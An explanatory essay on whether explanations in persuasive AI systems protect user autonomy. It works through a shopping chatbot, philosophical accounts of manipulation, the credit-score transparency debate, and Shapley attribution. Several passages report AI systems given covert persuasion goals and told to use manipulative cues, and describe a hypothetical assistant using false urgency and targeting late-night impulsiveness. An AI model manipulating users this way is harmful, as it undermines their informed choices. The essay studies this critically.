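# Explainable AI in persuasive systems: what explanations can and cannot do for user autonomy

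## What does a persuasive AI system have to explain?

A persuasive AI system is one that somebody has designed or instructed to change what people believe, choose or do. Examples include recommender systems that rank products and chatbots that sell, coach or campaign. Steering, used here as a neutral term, means moving a person towards an option or belief that the system promotes, whether openly or not. Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Researchers and policy bodies have proposed it as a way of keeping steering compatible with autonomy, a person's ability to decide by reasons and values that they recognise as their own. In this setting, an explanation is information for a user about why a system produced a recommendation or how it is meant to influence them. A system may explain either one fully without addressing the other.

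Suppose a user opens the shopping chatbot on a retailer's website a little after midnight and asks for headphones under £80. One manufacturer pays the retailer to promote its models, so the chatbot has been instructed to favour them. The chatbot has also inferred from past sessions that this user decides faster late at night and seldom returns purchases. It recommends the promoted pair, mentions the price and the good reviews, and adds that only three are left in stock.

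*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers browsed a real Kindle catalogue and picked a book to receive afterwards. In one version of the shop, a chat model had explicit instructions to persuade them to choose sponsored books. The experimenters recorded which books people chose and whether they noticed the persuasion.

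Persuasion can also be what the user wants. Someone with high blood pressure installs a health coach that suggests a walk after dinner and sends a reminder when three days pass without one. The user set the goal and might well be annoyed if the app didn't push. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) points to wide consumer demand for such systems in weight management and education. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) lists health coaches, tutors and companions for elderly people among the persuasive systems that researchers have designed for benevolent purposes. It also includes a question that gives reason to examine even the health coach: "Whose interests does the AI serve and how would one really know?" The reminders might look the same even if a supplement company began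 paying for mentions.

### How explanation became a safeguard

In *Risk and Exposure of XAI in Persuasion and Argumentation*, Carli, Najjar and Calvaresi trace explainable AI back to the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, which reasoned from hand-written rules. Interest faded when enthusiasm for AI as a whole fell. It returned in the 2010s because the machine-learning models that now gave the best results were black boxes. Observers could see their inputs and outputs, but not how one led to the other.

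People want explanations of an AI system for different reasons. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) separates "RED" explanations, which help developers explore and debug a model, from "BLUE" ones, which serve end users and address trust, ethics and legal responsibility. An engineer who finds the shopping assistant recommending discontinued headphones needs a RED explanation, while a customer using the assistant needs a BLUE one.

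*Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems* (2020) sets out the argument for explanation as a protection against undue influence. Personalised recommendations usually try to influence a decision, and influence that subverts a person's decision-making reduces their autonomy. Designers should therefore tell users what the system does, what effects it may have and what control they have over it.

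Carli and colleagues identify several arguments for this proposal. People may have a right to know why a machine's suggestion affected them, and may need that knowledge to claim compensation. Users who understand the system should also be safer, because they can tell its mistakes from its good advice, and freer to choose. Carli and colleagues doubt that an explanation achieves any of this on its own. The safety argument, for instance, assumes that users engage with what they read and form an accurate picture of the system from it, and neither is guaranteed. Even if users were perfectly attentive, someone would first have to decide which of several things the explanation should explain.

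### Five things an explanation can be about

*Transparency in persuasive technology, immersive technology, and online marketing* (Wang, Bush-Evans and colleagues, 2022) reviews 71 articles and finds no consensus on what transparency consists of. Its own framework distinguishes the computing process, the persuasive intent and techniques, the data a system collects, and advertising intent. It also says that transparency "involves far more than XAI". Applying similar distinctions to a single recommendation yields five questions, which are answered truthfully below for the shopping assistant.

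| Question | A truthful answer |
|---|---|
| Why this item? | These headphones cost less than £80 and have good reviews. |
| How does the system work in general? | It ranks products by how likely customers are to buy them, and a language model writes the reply. |
| Whose goal does it serve? | The manufacturer pays the retailer to promote this brand. |
| Which persuasive tactic does it use? | The low-stock message is there to create urgency. |
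| What has it inferred about the user? | This customer decides quickly after 11 p.m. and rarely returns a purchase. |

If the assistant explains only that it chose these headphones for their price and reviews, the user cannot tell from the explanation how the shop ranks its products, or whether it takes money from manufacturers, uses urgency messages or records users' habits. A shop that ranked its products differently and did none of those other things could justify the same headphones with the same reasons.

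A general description of the system has nearly the opposite fault, since it applies to every customer and product. Knowing that the shop ranks items by likely sales does not explain why this pair came first tonight. If the description mentions that promoted products rank higher, it also partly explains whose goal the system serves, so the answers can overlap. The user would still not know whether promotion had raised this pair's rank, why the stock message appeared, or that the system had classed them as a quick night-time buyer.

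A "sponsored" label shows that someone paid to promote a product, but not how much the payment affected the recommendation. Headphones at the top of a list might have ranked first without the payment, or eleventh. The label also doesn't show how the ranking works, whether a message about stock levels is a sales tactic, or what the shop has inferred about the user.

Naming the tactic lets the user discount the stock message. But the user still does not know who benefits, because retailers also use scarcity messages for products that nobody pays to promote, and the health coach might use one ("two places left in Saturday's walking group") for a goal that the user chose. The user also does not learn whether the headphones are good, how the ranking works, or whether everyone sees the message or only people whom the system has marked as hasty.

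A list of the system's inferences shows what it has concluded about the user, but not how it uses those conclusions. The inference "Decides quickly after 11 p.m." could lead to a harder sell, or a considerate designer could use it to hold the order until morning. The list also doesn't explain why the system showed these headphones, who paid for the placement, or what the stock message is for.

Existing tools cover some of the five questions better than others. Petrocchi, Tiribelli and Calvaresi (2025), in *Beyond Technical Transparency*, argue that explainable AI concentrates on how a model works and rarely aims to show users what kind of influence they are under. Part of the reason may be that some of the relevant facts lie outside the model. The manufacturer's payment, for example, is a term in a contract. A method that examines the model can detect the payment only if it enters the computation,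 say as a number added to a product's score or as a line in the retailer's instructions to the chatbot. Even then, the method would show a preference for a brand but not who paid for it, which someone at the retailer would have to supply.

### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

The shopping assistant may manipulate its users, whereas a good health coach persuades them without manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative and whether it has to be covert, but El-Sayed and colleagues offer working definitions of rational persuasion and manipulation. Both involve outputs likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behavior. Rational persuasion does this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does it by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts for making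 quick decisions) or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making.

A thirty-hour battery is a reason to buy a product if the battery does last that long. The message "Only three remain" is false if the warehouse is full, and on this definition it is probably manipulative. The case is harder if exactly three do remain. The message is then true and relevant, but the retailer may still have included it because hurried people compare fewer products.

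The definitions are easier to apply to individual moves than to whole systems. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body. They add that an argument in a language or technical terms the audience cannot follow is not rational persuasion and is closer to disguised manipulation. By the same standard, most customers could not use a page of ranking weights as a reason, even though it has the form of one.

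El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage manipulation does to a person's autonomy while it is influencing them, whatever they end up doing. Outcome harm comes from what they end up doing or believing. A customer who buys headphones in a hurry because of a false low-stock message, and then loves them, has suffered process harm but no outcome harm. Outcome harm can also occur without process harm. An AI system may use good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person may then develop an eating disorder. Calorie tracking can help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight.

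An AI health coach can argue honestly and still harm a user, because the outcome depends on facts about the person that the coach may not have. An explanation of its tactics and evidence would cover only how it persuades. Showing what the coach has inferred about the user might help more, since users who see that it has assumed they need to lose weight can correct the assumption.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies that measured process harm and outcome harm separately. The studies had 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India and covered public policy, finance and health. Google's model Gemini 3 Pro had a covert goal in every condition except the control, where participants read information cards. In some conditions the model was instructed to use manipulative cues, and in others it was instructed not to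 deceive. The researchers counted manipulative cues as a stand-in for process harm, and used changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour, including commitments of money, as a stand-in for outcome harm. How often the model used the cues did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. The outcome measure includes changes caused by good arguments, so it cannot isolate the effect of manipulation. Still, a user who learned that the shopping assistant had used four pressure tactics would not know from that number how much the conversation had influenced them.

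### How persuasive current systems are

The best AI systems are now more persuasive than skilled people in text conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared the two in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a model or a human without knowing which, and rated it again. The models moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. The models' lead over professional canvassers was 5.9 points. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a model raised 21 pence more per person than a neutral chat did, while canvassers raised less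 than 7 pence more. The models' advantage seems to come from the volume of text they produce. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half, and a model restricted to human length and speed only tied with debaters who had received coaching. Most of the effect wore off, with the shift produced by the models falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later.

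In that study, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones, and their sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims. In their working definitions, El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on sound facts, from manipulation, which relies on misrepresentation, but these participants could hardly tell which they were getting.

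Evidence from ordinary use is thin, and it points to much smaller effects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their position on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, without announcing that it would. Their views shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered the topic, but that only partly explains the small shift, because the estimated effect on those who did receive the argument was still just 0.068. A passing remark may persuade people less than a sustained discussion.

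Observers of real campaigns report something similar. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and in foreign influence operations and found very little. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted answered its chatbot. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes a range of bottlenecks: getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not*, trusts the overall impression of real-world effects more than the experiments, and guesses that AI's skill at persuasion, broadly defined, falls between that of the median person and that of the median professional.

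All of this may offer little reassurance about the shopping assistant. The field evidence is mostly about politics, where a chatbot has to wait for a chance to raise the subject or win a stranger's attention. A customer who asks for headphones has already raised the subject and is paying attention, and the assistant is steering their choice of headphones. Tadepalli also explicitly excludes the case of an AI system that controls a platform's recommendations, as the shopping assistant does.

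## When does influence undermine autonomy, and does disclosure cure it?

When a manufacturer pays for a retailer's shopping assistant to promote its headphones, disclosing the payment removes the fault in the sales pitch if that fault was secrecy, but not if it was that the retailer chose its words purely for their effect on sales. The working definition from El-Sayed and colleagues, which covers exploited biases and misrepresentation, doesn't settle whether disclosure is enough, and philosophers have proposed rival accounts of manipulation that give different answers.

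### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The weak points may be common to nearly everyone, such as a tendency to follow other people's choices, or personal, such as being short of money or feeling low at a particular hour.

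They give covertness this weight because people live among many influences without feeling manipulated. Usually a person can notice an influence, allow for it, and treat it as one more thing to consider. On this view, a guilt trip that the target sees through is a failed attempt at manipulation.

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, defines influence as manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage" a person's ability to reflect and deliberate. This definition does not require secrecy. Without the word "sufficiently", it would cover a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice. Sunstein treats subliminal advertising as a clear case of manipulation, a deer-crossing sign as clearly innocent, and a website redesigned to draw customers to the most expensive products as borderline. A true statement can also be manipulative. Suppose officials warn that people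 who skip some precaution will triple their risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Sunstein thinks it reasonable to call this mildly manipulative, since the officials seem to have picked the form of the number that frightens people.

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), as Graff explains it in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025), holds that a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from certain ideals. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should respond to reasons, and emotions should suit the situation. The relevant ideals are the ones the manipulator accepts, so a salesman who alarms customers about a shortage manipulates them if he thinks there is nothing to worry about, but not if he sincerely thinks the shortage is alarming, even if he is wrong.

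Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, defends an "indifference view", on which influence is manipulative when the influencer aims to have some effect but does not choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the other person. For example, a politician might put a picture of "foreign-looking" people in an advertisement because it will stir up hatred, not because it gives anyone a reason to vote one way or the other. A manipulator in this sense need not wish anyone harm or want anyone to believe something false. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares such influence to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is speech by someone who doesn't care about the truth, as opposed to lying.

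### Three ways to sell headphones

Imagine three versions of the shopping assistant's recommendation. In all of them the headphones are decent and every statement is true.

In the unlabelled pitch, the assistant praises the promoted headphones for their price and reviews but does not mention the manufacturer's payment. The labelled pitch has the same wording with "sponsored" above it. The sales-tested explanation involves no payment. The retailer wrote a dozen true explanations of why its system ranks these headphones first, tried them all on customers and kept the one that sold the most headphones. That explanation mentions the thirty-hour battery, which did raise the ranking.

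Applied to these cases, the accounts give the following verdicts, several of them conditional.

| Account | Unlabelled pitch | Labelled pitch | Sales-tested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Manipulation, because the customer cannot easily discover the payment | The payment is no longer hidden, but other tactics may be | Manipulation only if it works through a weakness that the customer does not notice |
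| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Probably manipulation, because a fact worth weighing is missing | Less manipulative, depending on how the rest of the pitch works | Manipulation if it makes battery life seem far more important than it is |
| Violated norm (Noggle) | Manipulation if the retailer wants customers to think the advice is neutral | Not manipulation, if that belief was the only fault | Manipulation only if the retailer wants battery life to carry more weight than it thinks it should |
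| Indifference (Klenk) | Manipulation | Still manipulation | Manipulation |

All four accounts can condemn the unlabelled pitch. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, the "native" advertisement designed to look like an ordinary user's post, which they call a kind of Trojan horse. It is less clear which weakness the pitch exploits. It may be people's readiness to trust an assistant that seems to be working for them, though it is a little odd to call that a weakness. For Sunstein, a frequent mark of manipulation is that people justifiably feel betrayed afterwards, and a customer who found out about the payment might well feel that. Sunstein also allows for convention, since everyone knows that a car advertisement is there to sell cars. It is doubtful that people assume the same of a chatbot that answers their questions.

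The label achieves the most on Susser and colleagues' account, because customers who know about an influence can allow for it. But even they think notice alone is not enough. Customers would have to understand who was manipulating them, how and why, and a one-word label covers little of that. If the assistant saved its pitch for an hour when this customer decides quickly, the label would leave the timing hidden. Susser and colleagues condemn a similar case, in which a psychiatrist aims advertisements at people who seem depressed and times them for when those people are likely to feel worst. So on their account, disclosure could in principle remove the manipulation, but it would have to be much fuller than a label. They doubt that standard notices can be full enough, because short ones leave out relevant facts and long ones overwhelm the reader.

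On Noggle's account, the label corrects the belief that the advice is neutral, but it does not correct a faulty emotion. If the retailer adds the low-stock message from the original example, hoping to cause more alarm than it thinks the situation deserves, a sponsorship label would not change that intention. Sunstein would probably count the labelled pitch as less manipulative, because the customer has more to think about, but the alarm could still keep the customer from reflecting. Sunstein also concludes that consent can justify manipulation but transparency cannot, and a customer who sees "sponsored" and keeps shopping has not consented to being hurried by the assistant.

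On the indifference view, adding the label doesn't make the pitch any less manipulative, since the retailer still chose the pitch because it sells. The label may be manipulative too. Klenk notes that the form of a disclosure can be explained by motives other than revealing reasons, such as complying with regulations. A clear example would be a shop that tested several label designs and kept the one that the fewest customers noticed.

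Choosing a true explanation for its effect is only one way to manipulate people with explanations, but the accounts disagree about it more sharply than about the sponsored pitches. On Noggle's account, a retailer that does not care what customers think about battery life does not manipulate them, because it does not intend to lead them astray. For Klenk, that lack of care is what makes it manipulation. For Sunstein, the answer depends on proportion, because sellers can manipulate by drawing attention to a real feature that then seems far more important than it is. Susser and colleagues could point out that the customer can see and weigh the reason, although the retailer's grounds for showing it are hidden. If the retailer added "we show this sentence because it sells best", little hidden influence would remain, but the sentence would still be manipulative on Klenk's indifference view.

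Klenk objects on moral grounds to accounts on which manipulation ends once the victim is aware of it. If influence is manipulative only while it is hidden, victims can end the manipulation by being alert enough, so countermeasures may focus on educating victims when they ought to discipline manipulators. For example, a retailer could print "sponsored" in pale grey and blame customers who missed it.

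That warning is fair about how people might use the covertness test, but it applies less to what Susser and colleagues recommend. They ask whether the target could *easily* have discovered the influence, so they can object to the pale grey type, and their proposals begin with restricting the collection of personal data. A failed attempt at hidden influence can also be blameworthy, as attempted burglary is. Still, customers might reasonably resent having to keep checking for such attempts.

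### Manipulation and autonomy

Susser and colleagues think manipulation always harms autonomy, even when something else outweighs the harm. To be autonomous, in their view, people must be competent to think through their options and act on the result, and their values and goals must be ones they would endorse on reflection. Manipulation can lead people towards ends they have not chosen and make them act for reasons that are not their own, even when it is meant kindly. Someone whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight would be pleased, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause.

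Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that only empirical testing can show whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy. The sales-tested explanation seems to support this, at least if one accepts the indifference view. A customer who travels a lot and buys the headphones for their battery acts on a reason they recognise as their own, whatever the retailer's motive for mentioning it.

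The customer might still have a complaint. In a 2022 chapter, Klenk considers a version of *Othello* in which Desdemona really has been unfaithful. Othello's belief would then be true, but he could still object to the way Iago brought him to it.

Graff suggests setting aside the word "manipulation" and looking directly at the risk to autonomy. On Graff's account, people are autonomous if they can act for good reasons and those reasons fit their wider commitments and plans. Other things being equal, influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. By this test, the battery explanation would be objectionable if it predictably drew customers away from what they care about, whether or not anyone at the retailer wanted that.

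### The debate over credit scores

Wang (2022) argues in *Transparency as Manipulation?* that disclosure can itself be a means of manipulation. The main example is the FICO score, which more than 90% of US lenders use to judge whether a person is creditworthy. The public can find out what kinds of data go into the score and where they come from.

As Klenk reconstructs Wang's argument, people learn from the published criteria what a good borrower does, such as paying bills on time. A good score brings rewards, so people adjust their behaviour. Because the score also seems scientifically objective, they gradually come to see its standards as natural and necessary, and stop asking whether the system is arbitrary or unfair. Wang calls this the objectification of norms. It benefits lenders, who can charge well-disciplined borrowers high interest with less risk of default. Since lenders also hold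 much more power than borrowers, Wang concludes that lenders exploit a vulnerability for their own ends and therefore manipulate borrowers.

Klenk believes that Wang is right about the danger but that Wang's argument fails. Wang uses Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation but leaves out its requirement that the influence be hidden. Under that definition, exploiting a vulnerability cannot be enough on its own, because a manager who openly threatens an employee's career exploits one without manipulating the employee. Wang might answer that the criteria are public but their effect on people's thinking is hidden. Wang would still have to say which vulnerability the lenders exploit.

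Klenk finds it implausible that the tendency to treat norms as objective is itself the vulnerability. People treat many norms as objective, often to their benefit, and if that is a vulnerability, it's hard to see why sociability isn't one too. An unexamined norm also has drawbacks, such as false beliefs and poor understanding, whether or not a powerful company benefits from it, but Wang's argument depends on the imbalance of power making a difference.

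The other possibility is that transparency leads to exploitation later, by keeping people in an unfair system that they might otherwise have challenged. Klenk replies that the system was already unfair, so publishing its criteria does not make borrowers worse off, although it may deprive them of an improvement. Klenk adds that there is no evidence that secrecy would have led to the improvement. This second point seems stronger, because if disclosure had prevented a reform, borrowers would have a serious grievance whether their loss was called a harm or a missed benefit.

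Klenk repairs the argument by locating the manipulation in the motives of whoever provides the information. FICO's disclosures are not manipulative if they are a good-faith answer to borrowers' questions, such as how to get a better score, but they are if the aim is simply to make people think well of the score. A company may also have a good motive for disclosing information but a bad one for how it discloses it. Klenk imagines an organisation that sincerely believes in transparency and decides to explain its algorithm in videos. It is manipulating people if it chose videos to win favour with users and academics, but not if it chose them because they help people understand. On this view, unquestioned norms may result from manipulation but are not the manipulation itself.

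Franke objected to Wang that we can accept that transparency manipulates people in this way without concluding that it is bad. In *Why Should We Care About the Manipulative Power of Algorithmic Transparency?*, Wang (2023) replied that society has a moral duty to make algorithms transparent while keeping that transparency sensitive to power relations. In a later commentary, *Algorithmic Transparency, Manipulation, and Two Concepts of Liberty*, Franke (2024) examined what critics of manipulative transparency are trying to promote, using Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, which is freedom from external constraints, and positive liberty, which is living in line with one's "higher self".

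Constraints are easier to identify than what somebody's higher self wants. Attempts to promote positive liberty are therefore more likely to go wrong, and authorities can exploit them by claiming to know people's real wishes. Franke connects positive liberty directly to Wang's position that transparency may lead people to act against their true interests, and indirectly to the indifference view. On that view, a company that wants to avoid manipulating users has to try to improve their ability to decide, which Franke takes to mean increasing their positive liberty.

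Klenk (2024), in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*, replies that revealing reasons largely means giving people good information, which they need for negative liberty too. If negative liberty depends on how many doors are open to a person, the person has to know where the doors are. Even if the indifference view does belong with positive liberty, it concerns how people form their beliefs and desires, and does not prescribe what those should be. Calling a disclosure manipulative also does not settle what to do about it. It may be permissible if it informs people well, so regulating it requires a further ethical argument. Klenk adds that Franke's worry, if sound, would apply to all of AI ethics, which relies on many values that are hard to interpret and easy to misuse.

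Klenk's reply shows that the indifference view lets people draw their own conclusions, but one of its examples partly supports Franke's worry. It is accurate to say that an algorithm's output determines your credit rating, but Klenk says this gives no reasons to a reader who does not know what a credit rating is. The quality of information therefore depends partly on the reader, and somebody has to judge what that reader needs.

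### Judging an explanation by its motives

On the indifference view, people who try to reveal reasons but fail are not manipulating anyone, while people who pursue some other aim and happen to reveal reasons are still manipulating. Klenk accepts both consequences. A retailer that publishes a page of ranking weights, sincerely believing customers will find it useful, is not manipulating them even if nobody can follow it. The retailer with the sales-tested explanation is manipulating its customers, even if that explanation helps everyone who reads it. Klenk compares this second kind of case to deception, since a deceiver may accidentally cause someone to believe the truth.

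The comparison makes the classification easier to accept, but it does little to help a customer. Two shops could show the same explanation, one having tested it for comprehension and the other for sales, and a customer could not tell from the screen which was which. The view also counts a great deal of ordinary advertising as manipulative. If most of what shops write is manipulative, the word no longer identifies the cases that most need attention, and we have to look at consequences as well. Klenk agrees that consequences and people's vulnerabilities matter in judging how bad an instance of manipulation is.

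Most companies will have mixed motives. Klenk tentatively suggests that the wish to reveal reasons need not be the only motive or the main one, but it should be robust, meaning that it would have led to the same choice in a range of other circumstances. Regulators could look for such a motive by comparing the method a company chose with its alternatives. If the retailer's test records show that it dropped a more informative explanation as soon as a vaguer one sold better, its wish to inform was not robust.

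It is harder to say whose motives count when a language model writes the explanation, since the customer may be the first person to read it. Graff considers whether the company, its employees or the algorithm could have the manipulative intention that most accounts require. Philosophers disagree about whether companies can have intentions, and a company's public statements are too carefully controlled to be good evidence of them. Employees may each have done their own part without foreseeing the result. Attributing intentions to the algorithm is even more controversial. Klenk (2023) suggests looking instead at function or purpose, which are easier to ascribe to organisations and machines, but acknowledges that this does not fully settle whose motives count.

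Some philosophers define manipulation without requiring the manipulator to have intentions. Graff quotes a definition by Pepp and colleagues, on which an influence is manipulation only if its tendency to affect people in that way partly explains why it occurs. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* also uses a concept that does not require intentions, and identifies the algorithm itself as the manipulator. On this view, companies that produce such algorithms have a duty to take precautions before releasing them. Klenk focuses on the person affected, arguing in his 2022 chapter that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it. The person's complaint would then be the same whether the manipulator was a human or a machine.

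Pepp and colleagues' definition makes the shopping assistant's training relevant. If its developers rewarded it for completed purchases, it may mention the battery partly because doing so sells headphones, whereas if they rewarded it only for accurate answers, any extra sales may be a by-product. Graff objects that it is often impossible to explain why a self-learning system produced a particular output. In that case, nobody could establish whether the assistant's explanation was manipulative, because that would require knowing why the assistant gave it. Graff's own test avoids this problem, because a company can foresee a risk to its users without tracing each output to its cause.

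### Preferences that the system has to guess

A designer who wants to respect autonomy might let the system steer people only towards their reflective preferences, meaning what they would endorse after thinking it over. This is close to the second condition Susser and colleagues set for autonomy. They add that the reflection can be hypothetical, because people must be able in principle to examine their motives but need not examine every one. That makes the ideal more realistic for people but harder for a system to follow, because if users have never thought something over, there is no record of their conclusion and the system has to guess what they would conclude.

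The system would have to guess mainly from behaviour, which includes impulses that the user might correct on reflection. A customer who buys headphones within two minutes at midnight may be impulsive, or may have researched them earlier that day. The same customer rarely returns purchases, which could mean satisfaction or a dislike of queueing at the post office. After months of recommendations, the record will also partly reflect the system's own influence.

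Sunstein's objection to manipulators also applies to well-meaning designers, because people usually know their own situation, tastes and values better than outsiders do. He cites John Stuart Mill's warning that society interferes on the basis of "general presumptions", which may be wrong, or right in general but wrong for a particular person. One such presumption is that people regret what they buy at midnight.

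The system could ask users for their consent. Sunstein treats explicit consent as the easiest case, as when an alcoholic tells his wife to use whatever techniques she can think of to help him quit. Where consent is only inferred and the inference might be mistaken, he thinks it may make sense to obtain it explicitly. The health coach has an advantage because its user chose the goal, but goals change. Someone who asked in January for a push to go running may by June have a sore knee or more important things to do. The coach's data might show only a series of missed sessions, which could also result from a lapse of willpower.

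Franke's worry about the higher self applies more strongly here than it did to Klenk. A coach that overrides what its user says today in favor of what it calculates the user really wants is serving a higher self that it has partly made up. It could avoid this by offering reasons and leaving the decision to the user, as Klenk recommends. Yet Klenk notes that even people who want to reveal reasons need some idea of the other person's psychology, including their vulnerabilities. Susser and colleagues want companies to collect less of this data, which would make a pushy assistant less effective but also give a considerate one less information to work with. An assistant could show customers its guess and let them correct it, but it would still choose when to ask and how to word the question.

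## How are explanations produced, and do they report what drove the recommendation?

On Klenk's indifference view, whether an explanation manipulates people depends on the motives behind it, which customers cannot see. People with access to the system can more easily check whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports the factors that produced the recommendation. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) distinguishes faithful explanations from truthful ones, which agree with the facts, and plausible ones, which their audience finds clear and convincing. "These headphones have a thirty-hour battery" could be truthful and plausible without being faithful, because the shopping assistant might have picked the headphones for some other reason.

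An explanation's faithfulness depends partly on how it is produced. Zhang and Chen (2018), in *Explainable Recommendation*, distinguish two kinds of model. Some are simple enough that their own workings serve as the explanation. Others are black boxes and need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the model has made its choice. Zhang and Chen compare the two cases to people sometimes reasoning their way to a decision and sometimes deciding first and looking for reasons afterwards.

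### Similar customers and similar products

"Customers like you loved these headphones" began as a fairly literal description of a method called collaborative filtering. The system finds customers whose past ratings resemble the user's and averages their ratings of a new product, giving closer matches more weight. Suppose two such customers gave the headphones 5 and 3 stars, and the first resembles the user three times as closely as the second. The predicted rating is (3 × 5 + 1 × 3) / 4 = 4.5 stars. A related method compares products by the ratings people gave them, which leads to explanations such as "similar to the speaker you liked".

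Many later recommenders describe each customer and product by a list of learned numbers. They predict better than earlier ones, but the numbers have no intuitive meaning. As Zhang and Chen remark, a shop can hardly tell customers that it recommends a product only because the model gave it a higher score.

The shop can still use the old sentences, though. Yao, Wang and Li (2022) point out in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* that a similar-product explanation can accompany any recommender. Engineers can always find something similar in a customer's history, using a measure of similarity unrelated to the recommender, so the speaker mentioned in the explanation may have played no part in the recommendation.

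Yao and colleagues propose testing an explanation by deleting the products it cites from the customer's history, retraining the recommender and checking whether the recommended product still ranks first. The explanation's score is the best rival product's new score minus the recommended product's new score. If the headphones now get 0.62 and the best rival gets 0.70, the explanation scores 0.08, which is positive because the headphones have lost first place. If the headphones still lead by 0.05, the explanation scores −0.05, and the customer would have seen them even without the cited products in the history.

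In a survey about film recommendations, this score tracked people's ratings of explanations better than two measures of similarity did on six of seven questions. Overlap in genre did better on the question of whether the explanation helped people understand how the system works, apparently because a shared genre is easy to grasp. The feeling of understanding a system may therefore be a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful.

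### Dividing a score among its inputs

Other explanations fill in a template, such as "You might be interested in [feature], on which this product performs well." To fill it in faithfully, a shop has to find out which features influenced the recommendation. Feature attribution methods do this by dividing a model's score among its inputs. To use them, engineers need a model they can run repeatedly, the inputs for the recommendation being explained, and a baseline to compare those inputs with.

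One such method, LIME, runs the model on many altered versions of the input and fits a simple weighted sum that behaves like the model near that case. Another, SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. A player's share is the average amount by which the winnings rise when that player joins, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. With n inputs, the share of input i is

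$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's average score when it has only the inputs in S. The square brackets contain what i adds to S, and the fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

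Suppose the shopping assistant recommends products that score at least 0.50, and its ranking model has three inputs. F is how well the product fits the request. M is the seller's margin, which the manufacturer's payment increases. V is the fact that the customer is browsing late at night. The promoted headphones get these scores, with any input that is not listed left at its baseline:

| Inputs | None | F | M | V | F, M | F, V | M, V | F, M, V |
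|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Three inputs can be introduced in six orders. The next table shows how much each input adds to the score when it is introduced. The averages in the last row are the Shapley values.

| Order of arrival | F adds | M adds | V adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, M, V | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| F, V, M | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
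| M, F, V | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| M, V, F | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| V, F, M | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| V, M, F | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **0.25** | **0.25** | **0.10** |

The formula gives the same answer by grouping orders. For the margin, it is ⅓ × 0.10 + ⅙ × 0.20 + ⅙ × 0.30 + ⅓ × 0.40 = 0.25.

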